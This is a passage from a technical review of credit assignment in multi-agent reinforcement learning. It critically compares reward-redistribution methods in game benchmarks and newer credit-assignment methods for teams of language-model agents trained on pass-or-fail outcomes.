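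How much such an approximation lowers the score depends heavily on the task. Liu and colleagues tested a critic that connects each agent only to its nearest teammates. With 15 agents in cooperative navigation, the score was only slightly lower with six neighbours (−2,059) than with all teammates (−1,977). In predator-prey, it fell from 10,239 with all teammates to 3,163 with six neighbours.

Jing and colleagues' method also requires a separate reward for each agent, which an episodic team reward doesn't provide. Devlin and colleagues' earlier success with 100 agents on the beach task depended on knowing the reward formula, not just the team's total reward.

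MAPPO, which several reward-redistribution methods use as their learner, fell behind Yang and Liu's own method as teams grew in their comparison. The agents assigned computing jobs to servers of different types and received a shared reward throughout the episode. With 2 agents, MAPPO, independent PPO and Yang and Liu's method did about equally well. With 5 agents, MAPPO scored −21.6 and their method −11.0, and with 10 agents the scores were −29.4 and −9.7, even though MAPPO trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. Independent PPO scored −28.7 with 10 agents, so MAPPO's central critic made no clear difference. Neither version of PPO converged in much larger teams. The comparison covers one task and comes from the developers of the competing method.

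Their method, descent-guided policy gradient (DG-PG), trained teams of up to 1,500 agents. It relies on a formula from engineering that gives an efficient state for the system, such as a balanced load across all servers. For each agent, it calculates whether the agent's action moved the system towards that state, and mixes the answer into the advantage:

(1 − α) × (usual advantage) − α × (how far the action moved the system away from the efficient state).

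In the job-assignment task with 1,500 agents, DG-PG scored −10.4, compared with −10.7 for a standard heuristic that sees the load on every server and −29.0 for random assignment. The agents came within 10% of their final reward in fewer than 10 episodes on average, and training took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

Yang and Liu prove that the variance of DG-PG's updates stays bounded as the team grows, if α is set to its best value. But that value approaches 1 in very large teams, so the agents learn almost entirely from the engineering formula rather than the team's return. In their experiments with 100 or more agents, they fixed α at 0.9, which leaves a hundredth of the return's original variance. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents, this would be about 57, compared with about 2 for the formula's own signal, and it would keep growing with the team. The results therefore confirm that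 individual feedback is valuable in a very large team, but they don't show that 1,500 agents can learn from a shared return. DG-PG also can't be used where nobody knows in advance what an efficient state looks like.

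## What the experiments show

Researchers usually judge a division of the return by the score of the team that trained on it. The score matters most for building a working team, but it is only indirect evidence about credit. In the two-step door example, agents that train on their own rewards learn to press and go whether the model assigns 4 to pressing and 5 to going, or 8 and 1, and the team earns 9 either way. A higher score can also come from a better learning algorithm, a larger network or more careful tuning.

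A more direct test compares the credits with known contributions, such as step rewards that the environment calculated but withheld. A close match is good evidence that the model credits the steps that produced the return, but a poor match is harder to interpret because a shaping term can change the step rewards without changing the best team policy.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method and repeats the training. It can show which part is responsible for a good score if everything else stays the same.

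### Scores of the trained teams

Xiao and colleagues kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed the rewards it received. In Particle World, they used MADDPG with the permutation-invariant critic of Liu and colleagues. They compared AREL with RUDDER, IRCR and sequence modelling, an earlier single-agent method that uses attention over time. With 15 agents, teams trained with AREL earned the highest average reward in ball pushing, predator-prey and navigation. Sequence modelling did better than RUDDER. Teams trained with RUDDER or on the undivided return failed to learn the tasks. IRCR matched AREL in some navigation runs, but its results varied much more from run to run.

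In StarCraft, the learner was QMIX and the measure was the share of battles won. AREL had the highest win rate on two maps, one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side and the other with three Stalkers against five Zealots. On a third map, with nine units on each side, AREL and sequence modelling did about equally well. RUDDER won some battles on two of the maps, though far fewer than AREL, and IRCR was among the worst.

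The most informative comparison is between QMIX with and without AREL's rewards, because the learner is the same. QMIX did poorly when the reward came only at the end of the episode, and AREL's rewards improved its results. Xiao and colleagues also ran their copy of QMIX with immediate rewards on two of the maps. Its win rates were almost identical to the standard implementation's, so a faulty copy doesn't explain the failure. Qu and colleagues later used a different implementation on the same three maps. They also found that QMIX could hardly learn from the delayed reward, and that its win rate was much better with LaRe's redistributed rewards. Two groups with different software therefore agree that dividing the return over time helps a learner that relies on bootstrapping.

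The comparison with RUDDER is weaker evidence. Xiao and colleagues adapted RUDDER and sequence modelling to teams by joining all the agents' observations into one input, and a better adaptation of RUDDER might not fail as this one did. With only three agents, sequence modelling did about as well as AREL, and Xiao and colleagues infer that attention between agents matters less in small teams. But the joined input is also much shorter for three agents than for 15, which could also explain the result.

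Chen and colleagues compared STAS only with QMIX, COMA and SQDDPG, none of which divides the return over time. In their Alice and Bob task, the team gets 200 for reaching the treasure and loses 0.2 whenever an agent hits a wall. STAS reached its success rate of about 90% after 30,000 episodes, while SQDDPG began to improve only after 60,000. STAS was also the only one of the four methods to use PPO, so training independent PPO on the undivided return would have shown how much of STAS's success came from dividing the return.

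The success rate and average reward reported for STAS can't both be exact. Success in 90% of episodes gives an average reward of at most 180, but Chen and colleagues report 200. They may have rounded the values from a fluctuating curve. The figures for SQDDPG are consistent, because success in 65% of episodes gives at most 130, which is the reported average.

Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on six tasks, training every method with MAPPO. Three were battles in SMACLite, a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft benchmark. The other three were drills in the Google Research Football simulator, in which a few attackers try to score against a goalkeeper and sometimes defenders. TAR² reached the highest returns in all six. STAS generally did better than AREL, whose returns collapsed in the pass-and-shoot drill. Agents trained on an even split of the return stopped improving early.

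The reported results are returns rather than win rates because a return also shows partial progress. This makes learning easier to follow, but a team can have a higher return than another and still win less often. A SMACLite battle gives up to 20 points for damaging and eliminating enemies. Suppose one team scores 15 in every battle and never wins, while another wins half its battles with a score of 20 and scores 5 in the rest. The first team has the higher average return, 15 against 12.5. In the football drills, a team earns points for moving the ball towards the goal even if it never scores.

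Qu and colleagues tested LaRe in navigation and predator-prey with 6, 15 and 30 agents, using independent PPO. LaRe had the highest returns in all six tasks. AREL and STAS did relatively poorly, especially in the larger teams. LaRe also had the best win rates among the redistribution methods on the StarCraft maps, and its advantage was clearest on the hard map of three Stalkers against five Zealots.

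LaRe has information that its competitors lack, because GPT-4o is given a description of the task and of every number in the state. This description can reveal part of the reward. For example, the prompt for the humanoid robot specifies safe control without excessive torque, and the true reward includes a term for safe control. AREL and STAS have to infer such terms from the returns. LaRe's results show that the extra information is valuable, but not that LaRe would be better at learning credit from returns alone.

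To check that GPT-4o wasn't just recalling familiar benchmarks, Qu and colleagues invented a task called Triangle Area, in which three agents try to form as large a triangle as possible while avoiding three obstacles. LaRe again did better than the other methods. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the goal is easy to describe and the prompt still explains the inputs. LaRe would face a harder test if success depended on something the description left out.

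For CAST, Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results in Particle World and variants of its tasks.

### Results better than the true rewards

Qu and colleagues also trained independent PPO on the true rewards at every step, which the other learners in their comparison did not receive. Teams trained with LaRe did about as well, and better in some tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found similar results in football, where TAR² matched or exceeded MAPPO trained on immediate rewards.

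Rewards inferred from a total can be more useful than the step rewards that produced it. The true step rewards are only one of many ways to divide the same total, and in the door example, agent 1 learns to idle if each agent trains on its own true rewards. Immediate rewards are therefore a useful comparison, but they don't set an upper limit on performance.

Qu and colleagues suggest another explanation. GPT-4o's factors for the humanoid included stability, which the true reward doesn't measure directly but which helps the robot stay standing. A model that uses stability may warn the learner earlier that the robot is about to fall. This is plausible, but comparing total scores can't separate it from the effects of shaping or of a different split of credit among agents.

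The football experiments compared four ways of providing the true reward. Agents received either the team's shared total or their own individual contributions, and received it either at every step or only at the end of the episode. Kapoor and colleagues expected the shared total at the end to give roughly the worst performance and the two per-step rewards to give the best. They also warn that purely individual rewards can make agents greedy, which is another reason not to treat results with per-step individual rewards as an upper bound on performance.

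Their version of MAPPO also put the delayed reward at a disadvantage. It used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a step 50 steps before the end received only about 5% of the final error directly. Setting λ to 1 would have passed the final reward directly to earlier steps, reduced only by discounting, but with more noise. That setting would have better tested whether the team needed redistribution or just a learner better suited to late rewards.

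### Does credit follow contribution?

Chen and colleagues repeated the predator-prey test that Wang and colleagues had devised for SQDDPG. The test measures the correlation between each predator's credit and its closeness to the prey, defined as one divided by the distance. Over 1,000 episodes, the correlation was 0.36 for STAS, 0.27 for SQDDPG, −0.16 for QMIX and almost exactly 0 for COMA.

Even the correlation for STAS is modest, since closeness accounts for only about 13% of the variation in its credits. That isn't necessarily a fault, because closeness is only a rough measure of contribution. In the version of the task that Xiao and colleagues used, the reward depends on the distance between the prey and the nearest predator, so a second predator just behind the first adds nothing to that part of the reward. Closeness is also calculated as one divided by the distance, which gives most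 of the weight to moments near contact. A predator at a distance of 0.1 counts ten times as much as one at a distance of 1.

Closeness also describes where an agent is, while credit should reflect what it did there, so the test is unsuitable for COMA. In any given situation, COMA's advantages average to zero over the agent's choices, however close the agent is to the prey. Their expected correlation with its current closeness is therefore zero whether COMA's credits are perfect or its critic has learned nothing. If Chen and colleagues used this advantage as COMA's credit, their result follows from the formula and isn't evidence against the method.

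QMIX's result has a different problem. Its agents' individual scores are not shares of a reward, and their levels have no clear meaning. The fairest comparison in the test is between STAS and SQDDPG, which both estimate shares based on the Shapley value, and STAS did somewhat better.

Chen and colleagues probably didn't score all the methods on samples of the same size. For a given correlation, the p-value depends on the number of observations, so the published figures imply a sample size for each method. COMA's figures imply about 75,000 observations, which is what three agents would produce in 1,000 episodes of 25 steps. The figures for the other methods imply only about 7,000 to 9,000. The tiny p-values for STAS and SQDDPG also overstate the certainty, because successive steps of one chase are not independent observations.

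Qu and colleagues used a better standard by comparing LaRe's rewards with the withheld step rewards. On a simulated running robot, the average difference was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for ordinary least squares on the raw state. On a robot arm, the errors were 0.0002 for LaRe and 0.004 for least squares. These results show that LaRe can recover rewards for individual time steps, but each robot is a single agent, so they provide no evidence about credit within a team.

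CAST's masks are another way to check credit against a known answer. In Particle World's navigation task, a correct mask should keep the inputs that determine collisions and distances to landmarks, and discard the rest. Zhang and colleagues present visualisations of the learned structure as meaningful. Counting how many inputs the masks correctly keep or discard over repeated runs would be a stronger test.

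### What happened when researchers removed a part

Xiao and colleagues replaced AREL's learned attention between agents with equal attention to every agent. The table gives the average reward at the end of training.

| Task | Agents | Learned attention | Equal attention | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball pushing | 3 | −139.2 | −146.1 | 5% |
| Ball pushing | 6 | −282.4 | −286.3 | 1% |
| Ball pushing | 15 | −1,375.2 | −1,477.6 | 7% |
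| Predator-prey | 3 | 57.0 | 46.9 | 22% |
| Predator-prey | 6 | 259.8 | 229.7 | 13% |
| Predator-prey | 15 | 1,325.0 | 1,167.0 | 14% |
| Navigation | 3 | −241.5 | −244.4 | 1% |
| Navigation | 6 | −3,541.2 | −3,648.6 | 3% |
| Navigation | 15 | −2,206.2 | −2,301.1 | 4% |

Learned attention did better in all nine comparisons. If it made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 500 attempts. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is small outside predator-prey, and Xiao and colleagues go too far in calling the agent-attention block crucial. The benefit grows with team size in navigation, but in predator-prey the percentage gain is largest with three agents.

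The penalty for uneven rewards made a larger difference. Besides varying its strength, Xiao and colleagues tried two other penalties in teams of 15. One penalised the absolute size of the rewards, which pushes many of them to zero, and the agents did much worse. The other penalised their squared size, which discourages large spikes, and the agents did almost as well as with the variance penalty. Spreading the reward over many steps helped in these tasks, where the return builds up gradually. Adding attention layers barely affected the final reward in ball pushing.

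Xiao and colleagues found that mixing some of the original reward into the fitted rewards helped on the StarCraft map with two Stalkers and three Zealots. This suggests that the fitted rewards missed or distorted something useful in the true return.

The ablations of STAS do not show whether the Shapley calculation improves the policies. Chen and colleagues varied the number of sampled coalitions and the number of layers in the stacked variant, STAS-ML. One layer gave unstable results, while three and five did about equally well. The paper reports no version with ordinary attention across agents, or with an equal split of each step's reward. STAS-ML, whose outputs no longer have a clear interpretation as Shapley values, did better than STAS in predator-prey with three agents and about the same in the other Particle World tasks.

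TAR² assigns credit using information about how the episode ended. In theory, this can make a good last action look worse than a bad one, but performance fell significantly when ablations removed the information, so its benefits outweighed that risk in the tasks tested. Without normalisation, which keeps the total reward fixed, training fluctuated widely and settled on worse policies. Fixing the total therefore makes training steadier, but this result doesn't support the claim that TAR² always preserves the best policy.

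LaRe's ablations give the clearest evidence that dividing the reward between agents matters, because performance fell when every agent received the same average reward. Performance was much worse when Qu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's factors with a learned compression of the state, so reducing the number of inputs isn't enough. LaRe also outperformed a reward function written entirely by the language model, with no fitting to the returns. This suggests that the model is good at naming relevant factors but less good at combining them.

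### Tasks that suit the methods

Nearly all of these experiments withhold rewards that the environment calculates at every step and reveal only their total at the end. This makes delay easy to study, because the same task can run with and without it. But it also guarantees that the final reward is a sum of per-step rewards, so there is always a correct answer for least squares to find, at least if the model's inputs contain enough information.

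In the Particle World tasks of Qu and colleagues, each agent has its own hidden reward, so the return is a sum over agents as well as over time steps. This suits methods that output individual rewards better than it suits AREL, which leaves the learner to divide the team's reward. AREL was paired with QMIX in StarCraft, which does divide it, but with independent PPO here, which doesn't. AREL's poor result may therefore reflect the pairing as much as the quality of its rewards.

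The results are still informative about tasks with additive returns, which include many real tasks, such as minimizing the total fuel a fleet uses or maximizing the number of parcels it delivers. They are much less informative about tasks where the return depends on the episode as a whole, like a judge's mark for a performance, or on many agents all succeeding.

Tuning may also have favoured TAR², the newest method. Kapoor and colleagues searched over similar settings for the reward models of TAR², STAS and AREL. According to their published lists, the search for TAR² also covered the policy's learning rate and the bonus for varied behaviour, but the searches for STAS and AREL did not. Unless the best values turned out to be the defaults, this gave TAR² an advantage unrelated to how it assigns credit.

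Xiao et al. and Qu et al. each used five random seeds per method, which is enough to detect large differences. If two methods are equally good, the chance that all five runs of a particular one will beat all five of the other is 1 in 252. Five runs provide much weaker evidence when the ranges overlap, as they do for AREL and IRCR in navigation.

### The same methods in different experiments

AREL and STAS each appear in later experiments by other researchers, who give a less favourable account of them than their developers did.

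| Experiments | Learner | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, StarCraft | QMIX | AREL first or level with sequence modelling, then RUDDER, with IRCR among the lowest |
| Chen and colleagues, Alice and Bob | different for each method | STAS, then SQDDPG, with QMIX and COMA far behind |
| Kapoor and colleagues, battles and football | MAPPO | TAR², then generally STAS ahead of AREL |
| Qu and colleagues, Particle World | independent PPO | LaRe first, with AREL and STAS relatively poor |

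In every row, the researchers' own method came first. This is common in machine learning, because people rarely publish a new method that performs worse than an old one. Developers of competing methods ran the AREL and STAS reruns, so these are useful checks but not neutral ones.

The rankings are compatible, since STAS can beat three methods that don't divide the return over time and still lose to LaRe, which does. Kapoor and colleagues tested AREL in its original form and in a modified form that gives each agent its own reward, and STAS generally did better than both, so the difference in learners can't fully explain why AREL came behind STAS. Their comparison is the best available evidence for preferring STAS to AREL, though it comes from two benchmarks and one learner.

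The results for larger teams are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues found that STAS still outperformed the other methods they tested with 15 agents, while Qu and colleagues found that it performed poorly as teams grew. Qu and colleagues built on the code that Chen and colleagues had released, but they changed the rewards and compared STAS with stronger methods. They suspect that irrelevant inputs interfere with attention in larger teams. One could test this by giving STAS the factors that GPT-4o selected for LaRe and seeing whether its results recover.

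Splitting the reward evenly consistently performs poorly in team battles. IRCR, which uses an even split, was among the worst methods in Xiao and colleagues' StarCraft tests, and in Kapoor and colleagues' StarCraft tests, the performance of an even split levelled off early. The even split came closest to the other methods in navigation, where the reward builds up at every step.

### Outcomes that are only a win or a loss

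In the StarCraft experiments, the agents trained on delayed totals for damage, kills and victory, and the researchers used win r
 rates only to evaluate them. A harder version of the same test would give the team 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a reward model would have nothing to learn from until the team won a battle.

Alice and Bob comes much closer to a win-or-lose task. Bumping into walls changes the return slightly, but reaching the treasure is worth as much as avoiding 1,000 collisions. STAS learned to solve the task in most episodes, so it can work with a nearly all-or-nothing return. The task has only two agents, though, and must be small enough for them to find the treasure by chance. It also gives a clear sign of progress, since a door opens as soon as an agent touches the right key. The twenty-switch door, which gives no sign of progress until every switch is right, would be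 a much harder test.

Qu and colleagues tested a binary reward on the simulated running robot, which received 1 if it finished more than 500 units from the start and 0 otherwise. LaRe's robot travelled further than those trained with the other redistribution methods, even though the return was no longer a sum of hidden step rewards. Qu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's factors are more closely related to success than the raw state is. Running far depends on moving forward at nearly every step, so a model can learn from a few successes that speed is valuable. A team game in which one agent's mistake can lose the match has no such steady signal, and a test with a single robot can't show whether LaRe would identify the agent that made the mistake.

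## Teams of language-model agents trained on a final outcome

Language models can work as a team by passing text to one another. For example, a planner writes a plan, a coder writes a program from it, and a checker reviews the program and submits it. If the team's only reward is 1 when the program passes automatic tests and 0 when it fails, the training algorithm has to determine which messages were responsible for the result.

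The text can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, cites a software-engineering system whose runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model chooses tokens one at a time.

### One advantage for a whole run

Many developers train such systems with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for agents. GRPO samples a group of G runs on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average:

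A_i = R_i − (1/G) Σ_j R_j.

Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. No critic is necessary, because the other runs supply the baseline.

As with Lin and colleagues' autonomous boats, training makes the choices in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. A clipping rule limits each update. At the usual setting of 0.2, text from an above-average run stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. A penalty also keeps the model close to a reference version.

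Suppose the planner, coder and checker attempt one task four times and pass twice. The average reward is 0.5.

| Run | Planner | Coder | Checker | Tests | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound plan | correct program | approves it | pass | 0.5 |
| 2 | flawed plan | works around the flaw | approves it | pass | 0.5 |
| 3 | sound plan | program with a bug | misses the bug | fail | −0.5 |
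| 4 | sound plan | correct program | breaks it while editing | fail | −0.5 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, would turn these advantages into 1 and −1. Either way, every agent, turn and token in a run gets the same advantage. The coder's correct program in run 4 gets the same penalty as the buggy one in run 3. Without the division, the planner's flawed plan gets 0.5 while its three sound plans average −0.17, so training on this group of runs pushes the planner toward flawed plans.

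Over many groups, sound plans should pass more often and the errors should average out. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, confirm that a shared reward gives each agent the right gradient on average, but that every other agent's luck adds noise to it.

A group of runs provides no training signal if all of them pass or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a group with both passes and failures a "mixed-outcome group". If a team solves a task one time in ten, about two-thirds of its groups of four runs contain no success.

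### Where credit can go

Zhang sorts the methods by the size of the unit that receives credit.

| Level | Unit | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Token | one piece of a word | VinePPO restarts the text at a given point several times and averages the outcomes |
| Segment | one stretch of reasoning | SCAR estimates a Shapley value for each segment |
| Turn | one complete response or tool call | IGPO credits a turn with the change in the log-probability of success |
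| Agent | everything one agent contributed | M-GRPO compares outcomes across different line-ups of the team |

Assigning credit to smaller units is more precise if the estimates are good, but it requires more estimates. Zhang classifies 56 methods as assigning credit directly, and only four of them are specifically for teams. Zhang declines to rank the methods because the papers differ in their models, data and computing budgets.

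Language-model teams differ from the teams in game benchmarks in ways that affect this choice. Their runs are often easy to restart, because a saved transcript may contain everything the next agent will read. The teams are also small, and each agent writes only a few messages. If each message counts as one action, a run with two to ten messages has far fewer contributions to separate than Cooperative Push, which has 375 agent-steps.

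A language-model agent has too many possible messages to list, so a method can't compute COMA's average over all of an agent's actions and has to sample alternatives. The outcome is also often just a pass or a fail. Training can still work because a pretrained model, unlike the agents at the twenty-switch door, usually succeeds some of the time.

### Replaying a run with one message changed

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, use restarts to measure credit directly. Their method, C3, stops a run just before one agent's message and samples n alternative messages from that agent. For each alternative, the rest of the team finishes the run c times. If Q_j is the average reward after alternative j, its credit is

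A_j = Q_j − (average of Q over the other alternatives).

C3 therefore makes the same kind of comparison as COMA, but with real outcomes instead of a critic's predictions.

In the main experiment, a Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor writes the solution. C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each plan. If three of the four solutions for plan A are correct but only one of the four for plan B is, plan A gets a credit of 0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. C3 compares each of the Actor's solutions only with the others for the same plan, so a correct solution gets a credit of 1/3 under plan A and 1 under plan B, where correct solutions are rarer.

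C3's credit is right on average but still noisy. If σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message, the variance of a credit due to the reruns is

σ² n / (c(n − 1)).

If two plans each get four solutions, and each solution has a 50% chance of success, the standard deviation of the credit is 0.35, so a credit of 0.5 could easily arise by chance.

Restarts also let researchers test the accuracy of credit estimates, which the game experiments did not do. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran each alternative to the end 16 more times and used the new averages as a reference. C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four reruns each, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. The correlation between two separate sets of 16 reruns was only slightly higher, at 0.73. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it remained below C3 even with four times as much data.

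Both agents started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and trained on 7,500 problems. The comparison methods were MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-relative score. Each method learned from eight final answers per problem. On the MATH500 benchmark, averaged over five training runs, C3 scored 82.8%, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. On three other benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

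The eight-point lead probably overstates the value of better credit assignment, because those experiments cut off every message at 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model already scored 88.5% on MATH500. C3 raised that to 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training collapsed. Much of the larger gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit.

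C3 also used fewer training tokens in the longer setting, at 120 million compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO. It used fewer because it reuses plans. Two plans and eight solutions take ten messages, while eight separate runs of two messages each take 16. With a third agent to verify the answer, C3 still used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

The formula for the noise doesn't include the number of agents, but credit is still harder to assign in a long chain because an early message may have little effect on the final answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues did four reruns for each of four alternative opening messages, then split the reruns in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem,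 so its alternatives are nearly equal in value. Based on the published variances, a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of reruns would require roughly 65 reruns per alternative in each set for the ten-agent chain, compared with one or two for the two-agent chain.

An exact replay requires the saved record to contain everything that affects what follows, including tool results, memory and the choice of which agent acts next. A random component can be redrawn, but this adds noise. Restoring a conversation doesn't restore a website or database that has since changed. Zhang shows that when something relevant is missing from the text, it may be impossible to tell from the record whether an action helped or hurt.

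*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, lists C3 as the only method in its collection that assigns this kind of counterfactual credit to individual messages. In these experiments the agents actually finish each run, although Zhang describes C3 as having a language model imagine the alternative outcome.

### Removing an agent

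A cheaper comparison leaves one agent out. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, apply this to a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, gives the Thinker a difference reward:

Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone).

If the Solver would have answered correctly without the Thinker's help, the Thinker receives no credit for a correct answer. The Solver's contribution can't be measured by removing it, because there would be no answer to grade, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's result and its result when working alone.

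Li and colleagues trained four models on MATH problems with GRPO, using either a shared reward or CCPO. CCPO scored higher on MATH500 with all four, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all the benchmarks, it did better in 13 comparisons and worse in five. On AMC23, a small test where each question is worth 2.5 points, CCPO scored 15 points higher with one model and 12.5 lower with another. CCPO also needs extra runs of the Solver, and the shared-reward teams did not get the same additional compute.

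GRPO makes part of CCPO's subtraction redundant because it already compares runs on the same question. A solo result that was the same in every run would cancel out. If the solo results differ, the differences don't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so they only add noise. Any advantage would have to come from the way CCPO rescales its credits or from the Solver's separate signal. Li and colleagues argue that CCPO lowers variance, but they compare it with a learner that subtracts no baseline.

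In larger teams, leaving out one agent can cancel the luck of the others. *Who Deserves the Reward?* trains a planner that hands subtasks to workers, with one Qwen3-8B model playing every role. Its method, SHARP, hides one worker's contribution and gets a new final answer from the rest of the run. The worker's credit is

credit_m = R(τ) − R(τ without worker m).

In one example, a worker looked up a population figure for 1931 and the planner correctly answered 92%. When the worker's report was hidden, the planner incorrectly answered 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

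SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but its formula is a difference reward. So when two workers find the same essential fact, both get 0, whereas the Shapley value would give each half the credit.

A worker's total reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for valid tool calls. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits, so the planner gets more credit for a correct answer that depended on a worker than for one it could have reached alone. This is a questionable incentive if calling workers takes a lot of compute.

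SHARP averaged 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks. The strongest baseline, MATPO, which gives all agents the same outcome reward, averaged 30.81. More than half of that gap comes from MuSiQue, where SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO 47.00, a difference of seven or eight answers on a 200-question test. Giving credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00.

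The extra evaluations nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Even after training, only 13% of worker calls had a positive credit and 4% a negative one. Hiding the worker made no difference to the result for the rest, so most of SHARP's extra computation went to calls with zero credit.

### Redistributing the outcome within one model's text

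Two methods for training a single model avoid reruns by redistributing the return over time. Both could in principle assign credit to a team's messages.

RREDCoT, by Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapts RUDDER to a model that reasons at length before answering. RUDDER trained a separate network to predict the return, whereas RREDCoT uses the language model itself. After each segment of reasoning, it calculates two probabilities: p_t, that the model would now give the reference answer, and v_t, that it would write out the reference solution. A segment's share depends on how much it raises them:

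share of the next segment ∝ (p_{t+1} − p_t) + (v_{t+1} − v_t).

If p rises from 0.2 to 0.7 during one segment and v barely changes, that segment gets a large share of the credit. The model only scores existing text, which takes much less computation than generating new continuations.

RREDCoT first splits the text at markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write. The remaining boundaries tend to fall where the reasoning could have gone another way.

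The estimate needs a reference answer and a worked solution, and it undervalues correct approaches that differ from them. Ielanskyi and colleagues accept this because most mathematics problems in the usual datasets have one solution, but they warn that the credits could be meaningless when several very different solutions are plausible. Long solutions also have very small probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token solution has a probability of less than one in a billion, so p will determine nearly all of the credit unless the software rescales v.

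Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, redistribute a reward over the turns of a conversation. In one of their scenarios, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should present in her place if she can't attend and otherwise only review her slides, so he has to find out whether she can. When the conversation ends, both record the plan they agreed on, and the reward is 0.8 if the records match and the plan works, plus 0.2 if the conversation supports it.

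The method, PaCPO, plays each scenario in two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend. After every turn it asks the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record now. A program checks this plan against both versions. The potential Φ is 0.25 if the plan works in its own version. Once the private fact is known in both conversations, Φ rises by another 0.10 if the plan from the other version would not have worked. The reward for turn t becomes

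r′_t = r_t + Φ_t − Φ_{t−1},

with Φ set to zero at the start and the end.

Suppose Leo learns in his second turn that Maya can attend, and the conversation ends two turns later with a full reward of 1. Φ is 0, 0.35, 0.35 and 0 after the four turns, so the rewards are 0, 0.35, 0 and 0.65. They add up to 1 because the intermediate potentials cancel and the final potential is reset to 0. If the final plan had failed both checks, the last reward would have been −0.35 and the total 0. TAR²'s guarantee lacked this final reset.

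Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations with a partner that did not learn. On 240 test tasks, the share that passed both checks was 20.4% before training, 25.0% with PPO, 26.3% with GRPO and 28.3% with PaCPO. PaCPO's lead over GRPO is five tasks, too few to establish a difference. Both methods produced workable plans on 52.9% of tasks. PaCPO's lead came from conversations that better supported the plan, and its potential does not directly reward that support.

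### When a shared outcome may be enough

*Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on a single collective advantage, with no individual credit. The agents learn their roles and hierarchy instead of following fixed ones. *Avalon-M1* supports this approach by citing earlier findings that independent PPO, with shared parameters and only a team reward, matched value factorisation and counterfactual baselines in StarCraft. It also cites a hide-and-seek game in which agents developed a division of labour from a team reward. However, the StarCraft benchmark normally gives rewards throughout a battle, so its results don't show how well agents learn from a shared reward that arrives only at the end.

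Li and colleagues' results are more direct evidence. With Qwen3-4B, training on the shared reward raised the MATH500 score from 46.4% to 78.0%, and CCPO added only 1.4 points more. With OLMo3-7B and a different optimiser, training on the shared reward scored higher than CCPO, at 87.0% compared with 84.4%. The pattern did not hold with Qwen2.5-7B, where training on the shared reward gained one point over the untrained team and CCPO added a further 2.2.

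Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis helps explain why outcome rewards can work so well. They prove that credits that subtract a baseline independent of the agent's own output, as COMA's do, can help only by reducing noise. In a preregistered experiment with nine agents, such credits reduced noise enough for the team to learn faster and to tolerate twice the learning rate.

The method that learns fastest may not have the highest final score. *COSAC* (2026) trained four small models that answered science questions in turn. Its method estimates each agent's contribution separately, and it had the best average performance over the course of training in every setting, ahead of both C3 and a shared reward. In one setting, however, the shared reward had a higher average score than COSAC at the end of training, though the error bars overlapped. The test used only ten questions, too few to show which method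 is better.

Training can also combine a shared reward with other signals. In one set of experiments, *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives every turn the team's pass-or-fail result and adds a separate reward for correctly formatted output. A formatting error is easy to trace to the agent that made it, so assigning credit for formatting requires no counterfactual.

The case for outcome rewards is weakest in long runs, where a single reward covers thousands of choices. Zhang reports that agents trained this way can fall into an "echo trap", repeating the same actions because the signal is too noisy to separate useful steps from redundant ones. MAGRPO's collapse in the C3 experiments, where its final model scored 1.9% on MATH500, also suggests a problem with outcome rewards. But that was a single training run, and the collapse could have had causes other than poor credit assignment.

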